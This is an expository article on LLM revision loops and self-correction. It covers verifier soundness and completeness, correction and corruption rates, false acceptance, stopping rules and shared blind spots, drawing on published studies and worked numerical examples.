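# Revision loops with quality criteria beyond the model's ability, and the use of external verification

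## How a revision loop works, and how a criterion can exceed a model's ability

In a revision loop, a large language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) writes a draft, something checks the draft against a requirement, and the model rewrites it in response. The checking and rewriting repeat until a stopping rule applies. People use such loops for summaries, computer programs, plans and mathematical proofs. The procedure works well as long as the model can meet the requirement and recognise when it has done so. Otherwise, the loop may run without end, repeat itself, settle on a wrong answer or accept a bad one. A check from outside the model, such as a program that counts words or runs code, prevents only some of these outcomes.

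Suppose a resident wants a summary of a long council notice about a bridge. The summary must be at most 100 words and include four facts: the bridge closes on 3 March, the repairs last eleven weeks, they cost £2.4 million, and buses will use Mill Lane instead. The model's first draft includes all four facts but is 131 words long, so it fails the length check. The second draft is 92 words but omits the cost. The third restores the cost but is 104 words. The fourth includes all four facts in 98 words, and the loop ends.

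The generator is the model that writes and revises. The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects a draft, and may be the same model under another prompt, a different model, a program or a person. The stopping rule here might be "stop on acceptance, or after six drafts". The criterion is the condition a draft must meet, here at most 100 words with four facts present. It is separate from the verifier's judgment of whether a draft meets it, and only that judgment is visible while the loop runs. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole account of such loops on this distinction, since a verifier can accept an invalid draft or reject a valid one.

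### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, set out the design to which later work on the subject keeps returning. It uses one model, no additional training and three prompts. Write M for the model, x for the task, yₜ for the draft after t revisions and fbₜ for the feedback on it. Then:

- generate: y₀ = M(generation prompt, x)
- criticise: fbₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)
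- refine: yₜ₊₁ = M(refinement prompt, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

Each prompt contains a few worked examples for the model to imitate. Each feedback example specifies a phrase to change and how to change it. The refinement prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or when the surrounding program finds a stopping signal, such as a score, in the model's feedback. In the experiments, it ran for at most four rounds. The same model is both generator and verifier, and it gets the criterion only from the wording of the prompts.

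Across seven tasks, refined outputs from GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored on average about 20 percentage points higher than the same models' single-pass outputs, though scores on school mathematics barely changed. This average combines the share of problems solved with preference judgments, many of them made by GPT-4, so it measures preference at least as much as correctness.

The design assumes that judging is easier than producing. Madaan and colleagues observed that a model whose first attempt falls short can often still give useful feedback on it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had made the general claim a year earlier in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, writing that "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them". They compared it to a classical idea in complexity theory, that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class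 NP. For example, it can check that a colouring of a network never gives two linked points the same colour by looking at each link in turn, but finding such a colouring may take far longer.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that the analogy carries over. They argue that if a model works by approximate retrieval of text it has seen, the computational difficulty of a task should have little effect on how well the model does it. Retrieval is a doubtful description of current models, but the objection does not depend on it. Even if a short checking procedure exists, a given model may not carry it out when prompted to judge whether a draft is right. Saunders and colleagues concede a further limit, that some questions are no easier to check than to answer. Judging a proposal for solving climate change may require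 settling hard economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the climate.

Correctly accepting a draft is also harder than correctly rejecting one, because a verifier needs to find only one flaw to reject it but must be right that no flaws remain to accept it. A loop that ends when the verifier accepts a draft therefore depends on the harder judgement.

### Where ability gives out

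Saunders and colleagues trained their models to identify whether an answer has flaws, to describe a flaw, and to write a new answer using that description. Many loops combine these tasks into one or two prompts, but a model can fail at any one of them while managing the others. Some criteria are also beyond anyone's ability.

Sometimes the model cannot tell that the draft fails. For example, the summary says that the repairs end on 3 March, when the bridge actually closes that day, and the model accepts it. A false acceptance occurs when the verifier accepts a draft that fails the criterion. It looks like success to anyone who sees only the verdict, and it usually takes little compute because the loop ends early.

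Or the model can tell that something is wrong but not what to change, as when it rates a proof as probably faulty but cannot point to a faulty line. Saunders and colleagues suggest one way this could happen with summaries. A model might recognise a writer by style and have learned that this writer's summaries tend to have faults, without having found the fault in this one. Revision is then close to guessing again, though the loop can still succeed if the guesses are good enough and the verdicts are reliable.

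A model may also receive exact instructions and be unable to follow them. For example, when told to "cut four words and keep the cost", it may cut twelve words, including the cost. Better checking doesn't help here, because the model already has a correct diagnosis. The loop continues until a draft happens to be right or the loop reaches its limit.

Finally, a criterion may be impossible for anyone to satisfy, because it contradicts itself ("at most 100 words, and quote the mayor's 140-word statement in full") or has no definite content ("make it as good as possible"). Self-Refine's prompts include an example of the second kind, in a task where the model rewrites a hotel review to make it very negative. The feedback in one worked example is that the review is already as negative as it can get, but that "there is always room for more", and the model must try again. A verifier that imitates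 this example will never accept a draft. Conflicting tastes can also make a criterion impossible to satisfy. Saunders and colleagues note that when readers want different things, there may be no answer that none of them can fault. If no draft can meet the criterion, the loop can end only with a false acceptance or at its limit.

These failures call for different remedies. An external check can show whether a draft meets the criterion when the model cannot judge this itself, and it can sometimes show what is wrong, as a compiler does when it identifies the line that contains an error. It cannot give the model the skill to fix the problem or make a contradictory criterion possible to meet, though it may reveal the contradiction.

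### Sound and complete verifiers

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on training models to write programs that a machine can prove correct, uses sets to define the standard terms. For a task x, let Y be the set of outputs that meet the criterion and Z the set that the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound if Z ⊆ Y for every task, so that everything it accepts is right, and complete if Y ⊆ Z for every task, so that it accepts everything that is right. A false acceptance is an output in Z but not in Y, and a false rejection is one in Y but not in Z. Neither property is much use alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

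A small program could count the words in the bridge summary and search it for "3 March", "eleven weeks", "£2.4 million" and "Mill Lane". Its check of the word limit is sound and complete, once everyone agrees on what counts as a word. Its check of the facts is neither sound, because it accepts a summary that wrongly says buses avoid Mill Lane, nor complete, because it rejects one that correctly says "11 weeks".

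Tests for computer programs have the same weakness. *Propose, Solve, Verify* describes a program that should recognise prime numbers, with a single test that tries the number 3. A program that answers "yes" to 3 and "no" to everything else passes. Formal verification tools, which prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification, are sound relative to that specification, provided the tool's trusted core works as intended. But they are not complete. A theorem that Rice published in 1953 implies that no general-purpose analysis of programs can be both sound and complete, so such a tool will reject some correct programs until somebody adds hints to help the proof along. And if the specification leaves out something the user wanted, the proof can be valid even though the program is not what the user needed.

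A model acting as verifier can misjudge even very simple criteria, and Self-Refine's prompts contain another instance of this. In one worked example, the task is to write a sentence using the words animal, catch, horse, lasso and ride. The feedback twice correctly identifies "animal" as missing. The next sentence, "The cowboy catches the horse with a lasso and rides it", still omits the word, but the feedback no longer identifies any omission. The example meant to teach the model refinement therefore ends by accepting a sentence that fails the criterion, an error that a single line of code would have caught.

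An imperfect verifier can make two kinds of error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) distinguishes completeness errors, in which the verifier rejects an honest proof of a true claim, from soundness errors, in which it accepts a false claim, including when the party offering the proof is trying to deceive it. The generator in a revision loop need not be trying to deceive the verifier, but rewriting a draft until it passes is in effect a search for whatever the verifier accepts. A false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary first drafts may therefore be too low for the fifth draft. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a model working near the limit of its competence may raise spurious objections to good arguments and also miss the flaws in bad ones, so that both completeness and soundness fail. A model is in this position when it has to apply criteria beyond its ability.

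*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes loops in which a model suggests plans and external programs check them. The loop's soundness comes from the checking programs, while its completeness depends on whether the model can generate all the candidates that might be needed. A loop with a sound verifier therefore never outputs a wrong plan, but it may not output any plan.

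### Stopping, settling and being right

Whether the loop stops, whether the text stops changing, and whether the result is correct are separate questions, but people often take an answer to one as an answer to another.

It is easy to guarantee that a revision loop stops. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) proves that a loop with an unconditional round limit halts regardless of the drafts it contains, because a counter rises by one each round and the program exits at the limit. The proof does not address the quality of the text, however elaborate the practical stopping rules are.

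It is harder to prove that a revision loop settles on a fixed point, a draft that further revision leaves unchanged. In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava claimed that a writer-and-critic loop always approaches one. Shrivastava treated revision as a contraction, a mapping that brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's theorem, repeating such a mapping from any starting point leads to a single fixed point. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has established such a factor for a language model and because the same input can produce different outputs on different calls. The revised method measures how much the meaning changes from one draft to the next, and can stop the loop when the change stays small for several rounds. It also tracks a separate quality score, because a loop can converge quickly without converging on a good draft.

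In the bridge summary example, the generator may return the same 92-word draft without the cost every round, so the text has settled but is still wrong. It may instead alternate between 104 words with the cost and 92 without, in which case the text never settles and only the limit on rounds ends the loop. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, describe a similar problem in formal mathematics, where a model keeps proposing variations on a sequence of proof steps that cannot succeed, changing the text each time without getting closer to a proof.

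A loop can also lose a correct draft. In a motivating example from Wu and colleagues, the verifier wrongly rejects a valid plan, the repair damages it, and the verifier wrongly accepts the damaged version, so the loop stops with a worse plan than it started with. The result therefore also depends on which draft the loop returns. Self-Refine normally returns the last one. When inventing acronyms, where improving the pronunciation can make the spelling worse, it returns the highest-scoring draft from any round, but the model itself assigns the scores.

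### What makes a check external

A check is external when its verdict depends on something other than a model's judgement: the result of running a program, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language), a source text, or a person who knows the subject. Self-Refine's feedback step is not external, because its inputs are a fixed prompt, the task and the draft, and the model already had the task and wrote the draft before the check began. Revision without an external check is self-correction in the narrow sense. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, call it "intrinsic" and use "self-correction" more widely, to include loops with tools. They also class feedback from a stronger model as external information, but although that feedback comes from outside the generator, its verdict is still a model's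 judgement.

Many checks are only partly external. When a model looks up an article to check a claim, it relies on its own reading of the article as well as the article itself. When a model writes the tests for its own program, running them shows whether the program passes, but the model has chosen what counts as passing. An external check can also be unsound, as the search for "Mill Lane" showed.

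A second call to the same model is a weaker check, but it may catch a chance slip, such as a miscopied figure, because the model may not repeat it. It is much less likely to catch an error caused by a fact the model has learned wrongly or a condition it habitually overlooks. Such an error is a shared blind spot, which the generator and verifier both miss however often the check is repeated. Saunders and colleagues trained writer and critic as a single model, expecting that the critic would also know about any mistake the writer "knows about". By the same reasoning, the critic would miss the mistakes the writer does not know about. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study using questions about medical images, found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even in a fresh conversation that hides who wrote the answer.

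Independence is therefore a matter of degree. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes between a reviewer in the same conversation, a reviewer with a fresh context, and a different model. A fresh context removes the reasoning that led to the draft, and a different model also removes the shared parameters. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they come from one developer or share a base architecture. Agreement among five models is thus weaker evidence than agreement among five independent reviewers would be, whereas any errors a word counter makes are unrelated to how the draft was produced.

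## A simple mathematics of improvement, stopping and false acceptance

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and then revises every answer once. Some wrong answers become right, some right answers become wrong, and the change in accuracy is the difference between the two. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that one revision makes right. The corruption rate, g, is the share of right answers that one revision makes wrong. If Aₜ is the share of answers that are right after t rounds, then

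Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁(1 − g) + (1 − Aₜ₋₁)c

The first term represents the right answers that stay right after the round, and the second represents the wrong answers that the round corrects. Each revision replaces the previous answer, since this model has no step for accepting or rejecting a draft.

The rates c = 0.10 and g = 0.05 are illustrative, not measured. With these rates, if 100 of the 200 answers are right, one round repairs 10 and spoils 5, leaving 105 right. If 160 are right, it repairs 4 and spoils 8, leaving 156. The second set gets worse at the same rates because it has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil.

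Repeated revision brings both sets to the same accuracy. Gains and losses balance when (1 − A)c = Ag, which gives A = c/(c + g), or 67% here. Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − c − g, here 0.85. A set that starts at 50% rises to 52.5% after one round, 59% after five and 63% after ten, while a set that starts at 80% falls to 78%, 73% and 69% after the same numbers of rounds. The starting accuracy affects only how long accuracy takes to get close to the limit, unless both rates are zero, in which case no answer changes, or both are one, in which case every answer flips in every round.

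The 67% limit is a fixed point for accuracy, but individual answers keep changing. At that accuracy, each round still makes about seven right answers wrong and corrects about seven wrong ones, so anyone watching only the score would think the answers had stopped changing.

One more round helps only if (1 − A)c is greater than Ag, or equivalently if

c/g > A/(1 − A)

The right-hand side is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at 95% accuracy, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5%, because c cannot exceed one.

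Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured correction and corruption rates for a range of open models. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled 19% of its right answers, but it had few to spoil, so its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. The larger model spoiled only 5%, yet its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2%. At that starting accuracy, its correction rate had to be more than eight times its corruption rate for revision to help, and it was about six times. Across the 29 models in the study, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

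### How well the two rates predict accuracy

The equation is true by definition for a single round, because it only counts which answers changed. The empirical claim is that the rates stay the same in later rounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the recurrence and its limit and tested this claim on eight models and eight datasets in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated c and g from a single revision, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and compared the prediction with the models' actual accuracy when asked each question again.

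The predicted curves closely match the observed ones. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, both rates stayed nearly constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues also supplied a mix of right and wrong first answers so that this model started at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% accuracy, and every run approached the same final value. They call this value an upper bound, although the run that started at 100% fell to it.

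Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently derived the same break-even rule and applied it to seven models on three sets of reasoning questions. Only o3-mini (up 3.4 percentage points), Claude Opus 4.6 (up 0.6) and o4-mini (unchanged) avoided a loss, and GPT-5 was among the four that got worse. A corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the two groups. The break-even rule gives almost the same figure, 0.53%, for a model with 95% accuracy and a correction rate of 10%. A loop can tolerate much more corruption on harder questions, so 0.5% is not a general threshold.

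Liu and Meng also changed the corruption rate directly, using a prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify its answer first. The rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can cause a loss of at most two points per round, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds. This is better evidence than a comparison between models because only the prompt changed.

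Reitich measured the rates with a different setup. One model wrote a solution to each of 500 arithmetic problems, and a second model solved the same problems twice, once alone and once with the first model's solution in view. The "before" score is the second model's accuracy working alone. Reitich used two open models, Mistral and Llama 3.2, and ran the experiment with each model in each role.

| Solution from | Solved again by | Right before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Right after |
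|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 83.8% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 34.6% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 85.2% |

With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 had a correction rate of 0.40 and a corruption rate of 0.27. The ratio was about 1.5, but Llama 3.2 needed more than 5 to break even. With Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral had rates of 0.80 and 0.06. Its ratio was about 14, and it needed only more than 0.53. Mistral with this help finished slightly ahead of Llama 3.2 working alone.

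These figures are not self-correction rates, because neither model was revising its own work. They do show that c and g depend on what the model reads, which tasks it gets and its initial accuracy, so they are not fixed traits of a model. The accuracies alone would also have hidden the 32 real corrections in the harmful direction.

### Where constant rates fail

The long-run prediction assumes that the rates stay constant, that the model's next answer depends only on its current one, and that the tasks are similar enough for one pair of rates to describe them all.

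Reitich tested the last of these with arithmetic problems at five depths of nesting. Rates from two batches of problems predicted Mistral's accuracy with Llama 3.2's help on a third batch to within 0.8 percentage points on average when the mix of depths stayed the same. When Reitich reweighted the third batch to contain only one depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth reduced that error to 3.8 points.

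Revision changes which questions are still wrong, and this changing mix can make the prediction wrong even when the questions stay the same. Suppose half the questions are fixable, with c at 0.20, and half are unfixable, with c at zero. On both halves, g is 0.05 and accuracy starts at 50%. The first round then gives a correction rate of 0.10 and a corruption rate of 0.05 for the whole set, as in the earlier example, and the simple model predicts a limit of 67%. But accuracy tends to 80% on the fixable half and to zero on the unfixable half. Accuracy on the whole set rises to about 56% after five rounds, then declines toward 40%.

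These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a limit of five-round tests. After five rounds, the simple model predicts 59% and the true figure is 56%, a gap that is easy to miss on a graph, and the error becomes large only in later rounds. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) gives some reason to expect that the errors left after earlier rounds are harder to correct. In that paper, a model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its mistakes, while one with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7%. This supports the idea only indirectly, because it compares models rather than rounds.

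Whether the condition on memory holds depends on how the loop is built. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer, whereas Self-Refine gives it every earlier draft and all the feedback. A model that can see this history may treat an answer it has already abandoned differently from a new one.

Reitich tested a chain of two steps. Mistral solved problems again with Llama 3.2's help, and then a third model, Qwen 2.5, checked and repaired the results. If the second step depended only on whether Mistral's new answer was correct, multiplying the two steps' transition probabilities would give the probabilities for the whole chain. The products were close on average, but in one group of problems a probability was off by 0.13.

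Even the order of the material in the prompt can change the rates. When Qwen 2.5 had to choose among four candidate answers to school maths problems, Reitich found that shuffling the candidates raised the estimated corruption rate from about 2% to 8% and the correction rate from 26% to 35%. Anyone who changes the prompt therefore has to measure c and g again.

### What a loop returns when it stops on acceptance

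A verifier that only accepts or rejects drafts does not change any answers, so c and g cannot describe it. The outcome depends on how often the generator produces a right draft, how often the verifier accepts right drafts, and how often it accepts wrong ones.

Let each draft be right with probability p, independently of earlier drafts. Let the verifier accept a right draft with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. In any round, the loop stops on a right draft with probability ps and on a wrong draft with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that it stops at all in that round is the sum of the two, so

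- the average number of rounds is 1/(ps + (1 − p)f)
- the share of accepted drafts that are right is ps/(ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a hard task has p = 0.01 and the verifier has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Of 1,000 drafts, 10 are right and 990 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 9 of the right ones and 99 of the wrong ones. The loop runs for about nine rounds on average, and only about 8% of the drafts it returns are right. The verifier judges 90% of drafts correctly, but wrong drafts are so common that it accepts 11 times as many of them as right ones.

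*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a system that draws many candidates and submits a random one from those that pass. This is equivalent to taking the first to pass, as a loop does. The probability of returning a right draft within N rounds is the share above multiplied by the probability that the verifier has accepted anything by then. More rounds bring this probability closer to that share but cannot raise it any higher. In the example, increasing the limit from 9 rounds to 40 raises the chance of a right result from 5% to 8%, and the chance of a wrong one from 59% to 91%.

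The size of f relative to p matters more than its absolute size. For 90% of accepted drafts to be right in this example, f would have to be about 0.001. Iyengar also proves that, with up to N drafts, the probability of success is at most N × f lower than it would be with a sound verifier. For ten drafts, the loss is therefore at most one percentage point at f = 0.001, but at f = 0.1 the bound is 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing.

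The figures for model verifiers can be very different from these. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. *Verification Mirage* found the same imbalance in questions about medical images, where the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong. A revision loop that relies on such a verifier has little protection against accepting a bad draft.

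p also differs between tasks, which makes long loops look worse than the formula suggests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a more thorough set of tests on it. The share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent. This happened because easy tasks end within a few attempts, so the loops still running are mostly working on hard tasks, where a draft that passes is more likely to be wrong.

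The best limit on attempts also depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. Stroebl and colleagues counted a right program as a gain of 1 and a false acceptance as a loss of 4, and treated computing as free. With those values, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. In the example with p = 0.01, where wrong results outnumber right ones by eleven to one, the loop is worth running only if the gain from a right result is more than eleven times the loss from a wrong one.

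### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

One remedy is to check each draft several times and accept it only if it passes every time. With five independent checks, a right draft passes all five with probability 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and a wrong one with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The average number of rounds rises to about 169, and 99.8% of accepted drafts are right. If checking stops at the first rejection, the whole process takes only about 190 checks on average, because most wrong drafts fail the first check.

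This result depends on the checks being independent. Suppose 2% of wrong drafts contain an error in a blind spot that all the checks share, and so pass every check. Out of 100,000 drafts, 1,000 are right, and about 590 of those pass all five checks. But 1,980 wrong drafts also pass because of the blind spot, so only 23% of accepted drafts are now right.

| Acceptance rule, with p = 0.01, s = 0.9, f = 0.1 | Average rounds | Accepted drafts that are right |
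|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 8% |
| Five independent checks | 169 | 99.8% |
| Five checks, with 2% of wrong drafts in a shared blind spot | 39 | 23% |

All three rows are worked examples. The loop with the blind spot finishes more than four times sooner than the one without, so it would look better by the usual measures of efficiency. Measuring the verifier one check at a time would not expose the problem either. If the verifier accepts wrong drafts outside the blind spot slightly less often, 8.2% of the time, its overall false-acceptance rate is still 10%, and five checks still give 23%.

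Adding checks can lower the share of accepted drafts that are right. In the blind-spot example, this share peaks at 26% with three checks and falls to 15% with ten, because each extra check discards some right drafts but none of the wrong drafts in the blind spot.

Iyengar states that, in general, extra checks lower the ceiling only when they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right answers. This can happen with majority votes too. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15% expected from independent judges with the same average error rate. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and success hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same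 judges shared fewer errors. The majority vote there cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

Requiring every check to pass works better, though not as well as it would if the checks were independent. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-mini checked competition proofs up to seven times, examining progressively smaller parts, and rejected a proof at the first error it found. It accepted about 16% of wrong proofs, compared with roughly a third after a single check, while the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 86%. If seven checks were independent and each accepted a third of wrong proofs, fewer than one wrong proof in a thousand would pass them all.

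*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) shows that if all the checks share one hidden source of failure, repeated self-critique can provide information about correctness only through that source. A fifth approval then makes the system look more confident without adding independent evidence.

Some blind spots occur even when a model knows enough to correct the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty output prompted corrections. Changing the prompt may therefore help a model correct some errors that it would miss if the same prompt were repeated.

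### When no draft can be right

Near-zero values of p are common. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on problems from MATH, a larger set of competition problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, helps less than one might hope because it struggles with much the same problems. On 38 of them, each model succeeds less than 5% of the time.

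In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) model a system in which a language model writes a program and a formal verification tool checks it, with four stages to pass in order. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, a stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take 4/δ. For any δ above zero, the loop reaches a verified program with probability one, which appears to rule out endless loops.

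At δ = 0.1 that means 40 rounds, and at δ = 0.001 it means 4,000. At δ = 0 the theorem does not apply. More than 90,000 simulated trials matched the formula, but Dantas and colleagues set δ between 0.1 and 0.9 and drew the waiting times from the distribution the proof assumes. The trials therefore confirm the arithmetic, but they do not test whether a particular model has any chance of passing a particular stage, and the guarantee depends entirely on that.

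Feedback can change that answer. The acceptance formula treats each draft as a fresh attempt, but in a revision loop a rejection may include useful information, such as the line on which a program fails. The next draft is then more likely to be right than the last. A rejection without details does little more than rule out one draft, and if the model cannot use the details it gets, p does not change.

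Suppose p, the chance that a draft is right, stays at zero. With a sound verifier, f is also zero, so the loop never accepts anything and runs until some outside limit stops it. With an unsound verifier that has a constant chance f of accepting a wrong draft, the loop always ends on an error, after 1/f rounds on average. At f = 0.1 that is ten rounds. The earlier loop, with p = 0.01, took about nine, so the length of a run is almost no evidence of whether the model could ever have succeeded.

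## Answers revised with no outside information

School maths problems are a strict test of self-correction, because each has one right answer and the model receives no new information between attempts. Self-Refine improved results on its other tasks but gained almost nothing on maths. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback step, since an error may be confined to one line and can be hidden by reasoning that seems consistent. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones, even if it objected only to wrong answers. Gains exceeded five points when an external source identified the wrong answers.

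In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that two early studies reporting successful self-correction had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. They tested the procedure with and without the key. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds. GPT-4 initially got 191 of 200 GSM8K problems right. Without the key, its score fell to 183 after one round and 178 after two. With the key, it finished with 195.

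These totals show only the net effect of the two kinds of change. Reitich works out that the fall from 191 to 183 means corruptions outnumbered corrections by eight. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 corrected between zero and nine of them and corrupted between eight and 17 right ones. The corruption rate is therefore between 4% and 9%, but the correction rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%. The run with the key is easier to interpret because the loop never revised a right answer. The rise from 191 to 195 must therefore be exactly four corrections, and five answers stayed wrong even though GPT-4 had further attempts at them.

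With the answer key, the model revised only its wrong answers, which added four right ones. Without it, at least 13 answers that had been right were wrong after two rounds.

On multiple-choice questions, revising with an answer key can raise accuracy without improving the model's reasoning. GPT-3.5 initially scored 75.8% on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. Its score fell to 38.1% after one round of revision without the key, but rose to 89.7% with it. A model that used the key to identify its wrong answers and replaced them with untried options at random would correct half of its initial errors within two rounds, reaching about 88%.

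Huang and colleagues also tried other wordings of the review prompt. After two rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's score on the maths problems had fallen from 91.5% to 90% or 91%, depending on the wording, and Llama-2's had fallen from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

Huang and colleagues raised two further objections to earlier work. The first concerns the number of responses a method uses. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate answers from the model scored 88.2%. The second concerns the initial prompt. In Self-Refine's task of writing a sentence from a long list of concepts, the feedback prompt contained instructions that the initial prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues added them to the initial prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and revising that answer lowered the score to 75.1%.

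### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model may revise badly because it cannot find its mistakes or because it cannot fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of problem, including sorting words, arithmetic and tracking objects that people swap. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution for four of the tasks. For the fifth, closing brackets, the researchers generated most of the labels with a program.

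In one example, the model has to sort four words alphabetically. It leaves out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step, but the word reappears in the right place in the final answer, so checking only the answer would miss the mistake.

GPT-4 performed best, finding the first mistake in a solution or correctly reporting that there was none 53% of the time. Annotators with no special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly. Asking a model about each step separately made it report more mistakes, even in correct solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra call is another chance for a false alarm.

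Tyen and colleagues then gave the model the true location of the first mistake and had it go back to that point. Accuracy rose on all five tasks, and few answers that were already right became wrong. A small classifier trained on different tasks also located mistakes better than a prompted large model did. They concluded that the weakness lies in finding mistakes. However, the location of a mistake is a generous hint, since it shows that the answer is suspect, which steps the model can keep and where to try something else.

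Models can partly distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, asked ten models classification questions and then challenged every answer. When the challenge was simply "Are you sure?", the models changed 36% of their wrong answers and 25% of their right ones. Because most answers were right to begin with, accuracy still fell by eight points. Across five wordings of the challenge, some of which invoked a teacher or a doctorate, models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy on average.

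### A comparison with human revision

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on the same task. A person or model first answers a question, then sees it again with the earlier answer and a short explanation, and decides whether to keep that answer. The second pass adds no other information. In other versions of the test, the earlier answer comes from someone else.

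The study used three tasks. In the first, participants read a film review and guessed the rating its writer gave, from 1 to 10. In the second, they saw a maths question with a chosen answer, possibly a wrong one, and picked which of four lines of reasoning led to it. In the third, they answered questions about the order of events in a text. The participants were five models (Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1) and crowd workers without special expertise.

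The people improved on all three tasks. Their average squared error on the film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00, and their accuracy rose from 83% to 88% on the maths task and from 38% to 40% on the order of events. All five models got worse at the film ratings, with errors rising by 5% to 29%. On the other two tasks, the models' scores rose or fell by less than two percentage points. Two newer models also did slightly worse on the maths task, with GPT-5-mini falling from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

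Part of the loss on film ratings came from the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with "another annotator". A neutral prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error reduced the loss but did not remove it.

To test whether seeing the first answer mattered, Tao and colleagues had each model answer the questions afresh, without its first answer, and compared the results over ten runs. On the maths task, revising and answering afresh gave statistically indistinguishable accuracy for four of the five models, while Claude did two points worse when revising. The models' second-pass explanations were also closer to their typical fresh explanations than their first-pass explanations were. They report no such control for the human participants, so some of the participants' gain may come from looking at the question twice.

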